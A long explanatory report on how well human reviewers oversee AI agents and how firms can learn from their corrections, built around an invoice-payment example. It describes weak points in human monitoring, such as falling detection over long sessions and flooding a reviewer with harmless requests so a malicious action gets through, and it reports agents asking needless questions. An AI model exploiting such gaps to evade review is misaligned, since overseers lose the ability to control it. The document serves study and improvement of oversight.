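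The trial compares wrong advice with right advice but has no group without advice, so it can't separate the harm from bad recommendations from the benefit of good ones. It does show that the training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect the doctors from bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with planted errors and 72 doctors, those who also saw accuracy ratings for the advice scored 7.6 points higher.

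In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answer to each, with its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

Forty-eight of the 736 decisions put the physician in the position of a reviewer who has done the work and is looking at a machine's mistake: the physician had been right and the model was wrong. In 31 of those, or 65%, the physician kept the right answer. The rate depended heavily on the sources. Physicians had rated whether each one supported the model's answer, and Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by that rating:

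| | Model right, physician first wrong: switched to the model's answer | Model wrong, physician first right: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support the model | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No source seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were more likely to accept the model's answer, right or wrong, when they thought its source supported it. The numbers for wrong answers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, the result suggests that links on an approval screen, such as the one to the supplier's email about the surcharge, could make reviewers more likely to approve a mistake.

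Reviewers did much better in a randomised crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), close to the rate its manufacturer had assumed. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong suggestion.

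The detection rate was likely below 90%, because some of the 120 cases were probably hard for people too, and a pathologist who would have been wrong anyway does not count as harmed. The trial does show that experts can work with a mostly reliable model and rarely make a new mistake by following it.

### Whether the person improves on the model

A firm deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know whether the person and the model together do better than the model alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

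The average conceals a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments, both using an AI that was right 73% of the time, illustrate this:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
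| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Human judgement helped most clearly in the bird task, where the error rate fell from 27% for the AI alone to 10% for the AI with a person. For the hotel reviews, adding a person raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

Medical results since then look similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors working with language models. Access to the model improved doctors' results in two of the trials, but doctors with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of them. The same seems true of the dermatology study. The model alone was right on 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources, as calculated from the published percentages. Physicians using the model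 were right 82.6% of the time, though that figure also covers other questions.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the person made the final decision. This matters for approval gates, because a reviewer who can only add objections cannot lower the detection rate, while one who can also overrule the machine might lower it a great deal. The counts from the Claude Code experiment give a rough idea of the range:

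| Rule for blocking a command | Commands blocked | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode decides | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either can block | 943 | 89.6% |
| The person decides | 143 | 13.6% |
| Both must object | 137 | 13.0% |

Testers would probably have refused more often if they had seen that auto mode had objected, so the last two rows understate how well a system that shows the machine's verdict would perform. But a manufacturer that lets a clerk release any payment the software has stopped is relying on the clerk to get those cases right. Letting either the clerk or the software block a payment also has a drawback, because the firm then has to deal with false rejections from both.

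The meta-analysis may underestimate people who review the same kind of work every day. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers it covered. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included a condition that gave this feedback.

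When participants received such feedback, the combination tended to do slightly better than the stronger party alone (*g* = 0.12), and without feedback it tended to do slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). The difference was largest when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues point out that none of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those ten papers could explain the result. The second-round improvement in *Looks Fine to Me* is also consistent with feedback helping.

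A clerk gets only some of this feedback, because a supplier who is underpaid will complain, but one who is overpaid by $500 may not.

For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms, such as those that produce the risk scores judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. He compared what the documents expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably do any of the things the policies ask of them.

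He argues that the policies can then make matters worse, because an agency may trust a safeguard that doesn't work, adopt a faulty algorithm, and blame the official who failed to catch the mistake. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it uses the algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. He does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

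The Claude Code experiment supports Green's main point, since 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The bird and pathology results show that his point does not always hold. His proposed remedy fits both kinds of result, because an organisation can measure whether a particular reviewer catches errors.

### Task, expertise and stakes

Detection rates vary widely from one study to another, partly because the studies count different things:

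| Reviewers | What they had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | A clearly dangerous command | One per session | 14% |
| *Looks Fine to Me* participants | A silent defect in code | One task in three | 39% fixed |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, shortest screen | A request that broke the instructions | One in two | 45% |
| Magentic-UI users in the third study | A wrong answer | One in two | 54% |
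| Physicians who had first answered correctly | A wrong answer from the model | About one in eight | 65% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, combined-effect screen | A request that broke the instructions | One in two | 76% |

In most of these studies, people caught a larger share of errors when errors were more common. If that pattern is general, experiments with many errors overstate how much a reviewer would catch at work, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The physicians in the dermatology study also did well when there were fewer errors, but they had worked out their own answers first, which a clerk approving payments usually has not done.

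The same people caught errors much more often when they could easily check whether the output was right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, nine of 12 participants fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, because a charge and an equal refund should obviously leave a balance of zero. Only one fixed a timetable program that merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began, because finding that defect required thinking of the case first. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

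For the manufacturer, comparing an invoice with its order is like the billing task, provided the clerk can see both. Noticing that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice under different numbers is more like the timetable.

Expertise in the task helps reviewers catch errors. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

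In one experiment, experienced radiologists caught more wrong AI suggestions than inexperienced ones, but even the most experienced missed more than half. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

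Those radiologists did far worse than the pathologists in the lung trial. The planted errors may have been more misleading than the real model's mistakes, and the two studies measured harm differently. A firm shouldn't assume its experts will resemble either group.

Experts may also gain less from the model. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The people who benefit most from a model's help may thus be the least able to catch its errors. That would be a problem for a firm that adopts an agent so that junior staff can take on harder work.

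There is much less evidence on whether higher stakes make reviewers more careful. People say they check more when more depends on the result. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the tasks had felt unimportant and that they would have tried harder on something serious. But no patient depended on the written cases in the Pakistani trial, and no tester stood to lose any work. None of these experiments compared the same task at low and high stakes, so they don't show that a manufacturer's clerk would read a $48,000 payment more carefully than a $300 one.

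A detection rate can't be calculated for decisions that have more than one defensible answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied how experts handle such decisions in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic released in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts worked with a coding agent to decide whether a policy should continue. At four points in the analysis, either of two methods was reasonable, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that method. The analysts, who did not know about the coin flip, chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the expected rate would be 50%.

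More than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both methods were sound, so these results don't show that the analysts chose badly. But a human decision may be meant to bring in the firm's own judgement, and these analysts mostly supplied the agent's. Their explanations would not have revealed this.

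The $4,800 invoice involves both kinds of decision. The amount either matches the order or it doesn't, so the firm can count how often its clerk gets this right. But there may be no single correct answer about whether to accept a $500 surcharge from a supplier the firm depends on. If the agent recommends paying and the clerk agrees, an auditor cannot determine whether the clerk missed an error.

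## Why reviewers miss errors and what helps

A clerk who approves a wrong payment may have trusted the agent too much, stopped paying attention, had no time to open the order, or forgotten how to check an invoice. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a break may help a tired clerk but won't help one who has forgotten how to check an invoice.

### Trust, attention, rarity and time

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had already written down the right answer gave it up in 35% of the cases where the model was wrong. Pure automation bias would have led physicians to accept nearly every suggestion, but when they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer only 64% of the time.

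Attention also falls with time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an article about the operators of automated industrial plants, cites research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. For people who answer permission requests, too much happens, but the result looks similar. The detection rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session. Making people record what they have checked may not help. Plant managers required operators to keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same could happen when reviewers tick a box labelled "I have compared this payment with its order".

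The effect of rarity on how many errors reviewers miss is harder to measure. Bainbridge argued that operators won't monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, but she gave no figure. Reviewers in the experiments generally caught a larger share of errors where errors were more common, but the people and tasks differed too, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of rarity. Measuring it would take an experiment in which similar reviewers saw the same errors in, say, 2% of requests and in 50%.

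Reviewers may also have too little time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents that work faster than people can review, and warns that this can go unnoticed long before a failure gets through. At the median pace of volunteers in the experiment with four approval screens, reviewing 1,000 requests would take about nine hours with the best screen and four and a half with the shortest. A clerk with five hours could finish only with the shortest screen, with which people approved more than twice as many unsafe requests as with the best one. The experiment set no time limit, so it doesn't show how people would do with the best screen if they had to hurry.

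A reviewer can also see an error and lack the authority to stop it. A clerk whose manager counts payments per hour, or routinely overrules rejections, may decide that a $500 surcharge isn't worth an argument. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that reviewers must want to do the job well, be competent to do it, and be in a position where they are rewarded for doing it well. The experiments on approval didn't measure how much this matters. Anthropic's testers and the volunteers with the four screens could refuse any request without annoying a manager, so reviewers at work could catch fewer errors than they did for this reason alone.

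### The ironies of automation

The argument that automation erodes skill goes back to Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote that engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine and take over when it fails. But without use, physical skills deteriorate and knowledge becomes harder to recall. People also build up knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

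Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A clerk who matched invoices by hand for ten years might know that a certain supplier never adds surcharges. A successor who has only approved an agent's payments would have had little chance to learn this. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

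Her article is mostly reasoning and has little data on how fast skills fade. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this loss of skill among doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

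The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of unaided examinations (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so these figures are not detection rates, and a change in the patients could look like a loss of skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, notes that the two groups of patients differed and that statistical adjustment probably didn't remove every difference. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation, and its search found no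 other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skills because of AI.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase, 31.5% in the second and 30.0% in the third. Between the first and last phases, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

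The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. They also mention a study in which doctors moved their eyes less across the image when such software was on, so the Polish doctors may have fallen into a habit of looking less, without losing any knowledge. That would not much help the manufacturer, which plans to keep its agent and would leave its clerks in the position of the Polish doctors.

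### Whether people will adapt

One objection is that these effects are modest and will shrink as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. If so, a firm that redesigned its work around today's findings would be solving a temporary problem.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. Second, reports of people struggling to pay attention are accumulating, and brain recordings have shown weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Third, agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects, so people may not have time to adapt.

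The second reply is weak because neither self-reports nor essay writing shows how many errors reviewers miss. The first is stronger, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after seeing their first-round results, so people may well adapt if they find out about their mistakes. The clerk often won't find out, and after several hundred harmless requests, the natural way to adapt is to approve faster.

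### Remedies for inattention and overreliance

Mitchell and colleagues compiled an inventory of remedies in six groups. Some make the reviewer think before deciding, and others reduce or reorganise the decisions. The remaining groups cover monitoring of reviewers, training, working hours, and the design of the reviewer's job. They recommend combining several, partly because breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time and so keep working when it slips. The inventory itself contains no test results, and the evidence from elsewhere is uneven:

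| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Trial with a language model, no clear gain |
| Fewer requests | Simulation, and a decline in detection during long sessions |
| Grouped requests | Proposal only |
| Breaks and rotation | Proposal for agents, with support from attention research elsewhere |
| A second opinion from other models | Trial with language models, some gain |
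| A second human reviewer | Proposal for agents |
| Practice without AI | Proposal for agents, with indirect evidence from colonoscopy |
| Rewards for finding errors | Proposal only |

**Judging first.** People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. To counter this, the clerk can enter the amount the order supports before the screen shows the agent's figure. A clerk who had just typed $4,300 would be unlikely to overlook a proposed payment of $4,800.

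Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether doctors do better when they see a model's answers before or after recording their own. The study used 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's answers first scored 85% on written cases, and those who answered first scored 82%. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points against. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who answered first scored 8.9 points lower.

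This doesn't show that judging first fails to catch errors. The model alone scored about 87%, and the researchers planted no mistakes, so doctors gained by following it closely. A better test of an approval gate would include a fair number of wrong answers. The dermatology study included wrong answers and had every physician judge first, but some still abandoned correct answers, so judging first at best reduces the problem.

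Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may also dislike designs that make them rely less on the machine. A developer that chooses its approval screen by user ratings could therefore end up with one on which reviewers catch fewer errors. Everett and colleagues found no sign of such dislike. In their study, 98% of the doctors who judged first enjoyed working with the tool, compared with 96% of the others, but these were volunteers who probably liked AI already. Six of the 43 doctors in the judge-first group also departed from the procedure in some cases, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers, while no one in the other group departed from theirs.

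Judging first also takes time. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. The manufacturer might have reviewers judge first only on large payments and a random sample of small ones.

**Fewer and grouped requests.** Turan imagines two systems, one that asks its reviewer five times and one that asks 300 times. A malicious action late in the 300 requests is more likely to get through, even though the second system nominally has more oversight. An attacker could exploit this by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests. Turan's capacity model and the decline among Anthropic's testers both suggest that fewer requests would help, but neither Turan nor Anthropic compared how much was caught by people assigned few requests and people assigned many.

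When requests are grouped, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. For example, the clerk could see a month's payments to one supplier on a single page, where the same charge under two invoice numbers would stand out. But one click could then approve 30 payments, so the clerk needs a way to reject a single payment.

**Breaks and rotation.** Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and moving people between work with and without AI. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display makes the proposal plausible, but answering requests is a different activity, and the right interval for it is unknown. Changing reviewers also takes time. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A clerk who takes over a half-finished reconciliation would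 also need time to learn what the agent has already done.

**Practice without AI.** Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. The manufacturer's clerks could process ten invoices a week from scratch. The Polish study is discouraging. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it (leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre), yet they found adenomas in a smaller share of these than before. The study did not test whether practice helps, because it had no group that used the software every day and might have declined further. The doctors also got no special feedback on what they had missed. Bainbridge held that knowledge develops through use and feedback, so practice invoices with known answers seem better than ordinary ones.

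**Rewards.** Mitchell and colleagues propose removing targets for the volume of work, rewarding good oversight, and barring anyone who benefits from approval from doing the review. These are sensible proposals, but a bonus for each rejected payment would also encourage reviewers to reject correct payments. A firm would have to reward correct decisions, which requires knowing which payments were wrong.

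### Second reviewers

Suppose two clerks each miss 60% of wrong payments. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

or 36%, and the pair catches 64%. The calculation requires that the second clerk be no more likely to miss a payment because the first one missed it. In general,

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

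The result can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. At 60%, the two clerks miss exactly the same payments and the second adds nothing.

Misses overlap even when the clerks never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that out of 100 wrong payments, half have an amount that plainly differs from the order and half are duplicates under a new invoice number:

| | Each clerk misses | Both clerks miss |
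|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong amounts | 30% | 4.5 payments |
| 50 disguised duplicates | 90% | 40.5 payments |
| **All 100** | **60%** | **45 payments** |

Each clerk still misses 60% overall, but together they miss 45%, rather than the 36% expected if their misses were independent. A payment that the first clerk misses is probably a duplicate, so the second clerk's chance of missing it rises to 75%. The misses of human and automated reviewers can overlap in the same way, as those of Anthropic's testers and auto mode did.

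Reviewers can also make each other less careful. The second reviewer may relax after seeing the first one's approval, or the first may relax because someone else will check. If both see the same information on screen, both will miss whatever it leaves out.

A language model can be just as easy to influence. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. Its list still contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where it saw those answers, compared with 3% of a sample where it saw only the case. Each sample had only 29 cases, but the gap is large. A developer who wants an independent second opinion should withhold the first one, since an instruction to ignore it may not work.

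A second opinion can still help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, some doctors saw accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's advice, shown as a number and a traffic light. The ratings averaged the assessments of three models from different families. Doctors who saw them gained 7.6 points (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). These doctors had also seen how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, so the trial can't show whether the ratings or the test results helped. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to share them. If ChatGPT made a mistake on its own, the other models might miss it too and give the advice a green light.

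A second clerk checking the $4,800 payment would probably help less by looking at the same screen than by checking it another way, such as asking the buyer about the surcharge without knowing the first clerk's decision.

### Seeded errors

A firm can test whether any of these remedies work by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries". The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was a canary, and the command never ran. The manufacturer would likewise have to make sure that a planted payment could never reach the bank.

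Suppose the manufacturer plants 20 wrong payments in a month and the clerk catches eight. The estimated detection rate is 8/20, or 40%. If the clerk also found 12 real errors that month, then

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ detection rate = 12 ÷ 0.40 = 30

so about 18 wrong payments probably went out.

This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 planted errors. The 95% interval for the detection rate is about 19% to 64%, so the total number of real errors could be anywhere from about 19 to 63. If the clerk caught 80 of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 25 and 36, but a firm with a few hundred invoices a month could hardly plant that many. Collecting results over a year would be more practical, as long as the work and the reviewers don't change much.

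The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the clerk catches 40% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones, finding 12 real errors means there were 60 in total. Copying past mistakes would make the planted errors more realistic, but somebody noticed those mistakes, so they may be easier to find than average. The firm can check the assumption by having someone re-examine a random sample of approved payments from scratch.

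Planting errors also changes the work. If 20 of 1,000 payments are already wrong, planting 20 more doubles the number of errors the clerk meets. This may make the clerk more alert, and the measured rate would then hold only while the planting continues. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Telling the clerk after each decision whether the payment contained a planted error should reduce this risk, and it provides some of the feedback that clerks otherwise lack.

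Seeded errors are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest responding to a missed seeded error with a break, a change of task or retraining, but an employer could use the same records to judge performance. Reviewers might then concentrate on spotting the tests, or reject anything unusual to protect themselves. Each reviewer also usually sees too few seeded errors for employers to compare reviewers reliably. If two reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching any given error, and each is tested on 20, their scores will differ by four or more over a quarter of the time.

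## Using human corrections to improve the workflow

Reviewers miss many errors, but the corrections they make can still improve the agent. Suppose the clerk changes the $4,800 payment to $4,300. That correction will affect later invoices only if the firm records it, checks it, turns it into a test and releases a changed workflow.

### From an edit to a release

The new figure alone doesn't explain what went wrong. The model might have misread the invoice, or it might have read it correctly and accepted a surcharge that the buyer never agreed to. Here the invoice really does say $4,800. If the firm stored $4,300 as the correct reading of the invoice, it would have an example that taught the model to misread invoices. The log therefore needs the circumstances as well as the edit:

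```
Input       Invoice 2041, order 118 and the supplier's email,
            copied as the agent saw them
Versions    Model version, prompt 14, approval policy 6
Proposal    Pay $4,800.00 to supplier 88
Decision    Edited to $4,300.00
Field       Amount to pay (invoice total unchanged)
Reason      "Buyer has not agreed to the surcharge"
Reviewer    Clerk 2, 38th request of the day, 41 seconds
Outcome     Blank until the supplier responds
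```

The firm needs copies because the mailbox will have changed by the time anyone investigates. It needs the version of the prompt (the written instructions the model receives) because a later version may already have fixed the problem. The software company or the platform provider may hold some of these details instead of the manufacturer.

Existing tools can store much of this. Azure's *Align judges with humans* shows how to attach a person's verdict, reason and identity to a trace. It recommends several reviewers, detailed reasons, and a collection in which at least 30% of the examples are bad. If only 2% of payments are wrong, a random sample would fall far short of that, so the manufacturer would have to deliberately include more of the wrong payments in the collection.

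Someone other than the clerk should then check the label. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb did this in a pilot with 40 customer-support staff and more than 5,000 cases. A language model drafted two replies to each customer. The staff member chose the better one, recorded whether they would use it and why, marked which help documents were relevant, and named any that were missing. A human expert and a language model compared these labels with what the staff member told the customer, and flagged conflicts such as preferring one draft but sending the other.

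A check like this finds careless labels, but it would miss errors by a clerk who sincerely misunderstood the surcharge policy. For the invoice, the second person should open the order and ask the buyer.

Some details are best recorded immediately. When Airbnb's staff named missing documents during the conversation, the checkers agreed with them 76.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% when staff named them afterwards. Timing made little difference to the other labels. Each of the four steps typically took one to two minutes, so the manufacturer would probably want full labels only for edits, rejections and a sample of approvals.

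After the check, a developer turns the correction into a test case. The test gives the workflow the stored invoice, order and email, and a fake payment tool, and fails if the agent proposes paying $4,800. The test should accept any sound response, such as paying $4,300 or asking the buyer, since the clerk's edit was only one of them.

An agent that refused every surcharge would also pass this test. To catch that, the developer can add a second case with the same invoice and one extra message in which the buyer agrees to the $500, so that paying $4,800 is correct. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, built similar pairs for small agents that had to either act on a request or ask a question. The request had the same wording in both cases, but only one case gave the agent enough information to act.

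Before release, the developer runs the changed workflow on the pair, on older test cases, and on corrections that nobody looked at while writing the fix. Airbnb split its data by date, using 90% for training and 10% for testing.

Small gains on such tests can easily be due to luck. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 held-out cases right and the new one gets 93, because it fixes five cases and breaks two. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The two broken cases deserve more attention than the three-point gain, especially if one of them is a large payment.

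The new version can then run beside the old one for a few weeks, proposing payments that nobody sends, before it handles real payments to a few suppliers. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes similar stages for Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. GitHub tests a new model on code with known results, tries it with its own developers and partners, and then runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

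### What each kind of feedback reveals

An edit is only one of the signals a workflow can collect.

| Feedback | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether the person liked the result | What was wrong, and any error the person missed |
| Edit | Which part was wrong, and a replacement | The reason, and any fault left in place |
| Rejection with a reason | What the reviewer objected to | Often, the right action |
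| Interruption | When the person stepped in | Whether the agent was wrong or merely slow |
| Later outcome | Whether the result held up | Which step caused a failure, and failures nobody reports |

Models seem to learn more from more specific feedback. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the passages they liked and disliked and say why. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Training on these small improvements worked better than training on people's choices between two whole responses.

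Later outcomes can show that a person's first reaction to an output was misleading. GitHub originally designed Copilot to get as many suggestions accepted as possible, but realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple ones. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. The manufacturer could similarly check whether a payment still looks right when it reconciles the supplier's account at the end of the month. This check can still miss overpayments, because an overpaid supplier may not report the error.

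### Why approval is a weak label

Approvals far outnumber edits and rejections, so a firm may be tempted to treat each one as a label meaning "correct". How much an approval reveals depends on the reviewer. With *p*, *d* and *f* standing for the same rates as before,

share of approved actions that are unsafe = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Take the detection rate *d* as 13.6%, the figure for Anthropic's testers, and assume that 2% of actions are unsafe (*p*) and that reviewers reject 2.8% of safe ones (*f*). Out of 100,000 actions:

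| | Unsafe | Safe | Total | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1,728 | 95,256 | 96,984 | 1.8% |
| Rejected | 272 | 2,744 | 3,016 | 9.0% |
| **All actions** | **2,000** | **98,000** | **100,000** | **2.0%** |

Reviewers approve about 97% of the actions, and 1.8% of those they approve are unsafe, compared with 2.0% of all actions. A rejection is more informative, but 91% of rejected actions are safe. A firm that trained its agent to avoid everything reviewers rejected would mostly teach it to avoid safe actions. This is another reason to record why the reviewer objected.

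Labels from the clerk in the earlier example who caught 90% of wrong payments would be much better. That clerk also approved 97% of payments, but only 0.2% of the approved payments were wrong, compared with 60% of the rejected ones. The firm therefore needs to measure a reviewer's detection rate, for instance with seeded errors, before it learns from that reviewer's approvals.

### Changing a rule or a prompt

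A correction can lead to a small change that is easy to undo or a large one that affects everything the model does. For the surcharge, a developer only has to add a fixed rule that holds any payment larger than its order unless the buyer's agreement is on file, and can remove that rule in a minute.

If the written policy is vague, software can help refine it. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes a system that uses an agent's past runs and developers' feedback to work out more exactly when the agent may call each tool. On tasks where the written policy differed from what was required, the system closed up to 82% of the gap to a human benchmark. Existing memory methods for agents achieved almost nothing on these tasks.

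Sometimes the fault is in the software around the model. In a study released in October 2026, Zavattari and colleagues found that in 45% to 67% of runs, agents built on three models repeated a question the user had already answered. The software had not shown the agents their own earlier question. When it did, the problem disappeared in both models the researchers retested. Training the models to stop repeating questions would have been an expensive fix, and might have taught them never to ask a question again, even when they should.

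The same agents also asked needless questions when a request was clear. When the researchers tried to fix this by telling one agent not to ask unnecessary questions, interventions rose instead, from 67 to 80 in one set of 200 tasks, from 65 to 66 in another and from 72 to 82 in a third. A rule-based program stood in for the human supervisor, so no real people were intervening, but the results are a good reason to test even a one-line change to a prompt.

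### Adding examples

An example can convey what is hard to put into a rule. When a new invoice arrives, the software can search past corrections for similar cases and add them to the prompt. The prompt for a later invoice with a surcharge would then include the record of invoice 2041 and the clerk's reason for changing it.

*MemAlign*, from the data and AI company Databricks, describes a method that combines examples with rules. A language model turns experts' written comments into general rules, all of which go into the prompt. The software also keeps the original cases and adds only the most relevant ones to the prompt. Databricks saw improvements after only two to ten examples. With five or fewer, written explanations worked slightly better than labels alone, which is a reason to ask the clerk to explain a correction in a sentence as well as click a label. The clerk's firm can also delete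 an example when a supplier's terms change.

Databricks built this method for automated judges, models that score other models' work. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues tested it on nine judges that scored data-analysis programs written by Databricks' agent. For the judge of how programs handled missing data, rules and examples together cut the average error by 89%, while rules alone did not reduce it. Rules alone also made two previously accurate judges worse. The researchers had expected the rules to help more than the examples, because they had only 50 programs to draw examples from. An agent that pays invoices might not improve as much as these judges did.

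### Calibrating an automated judge

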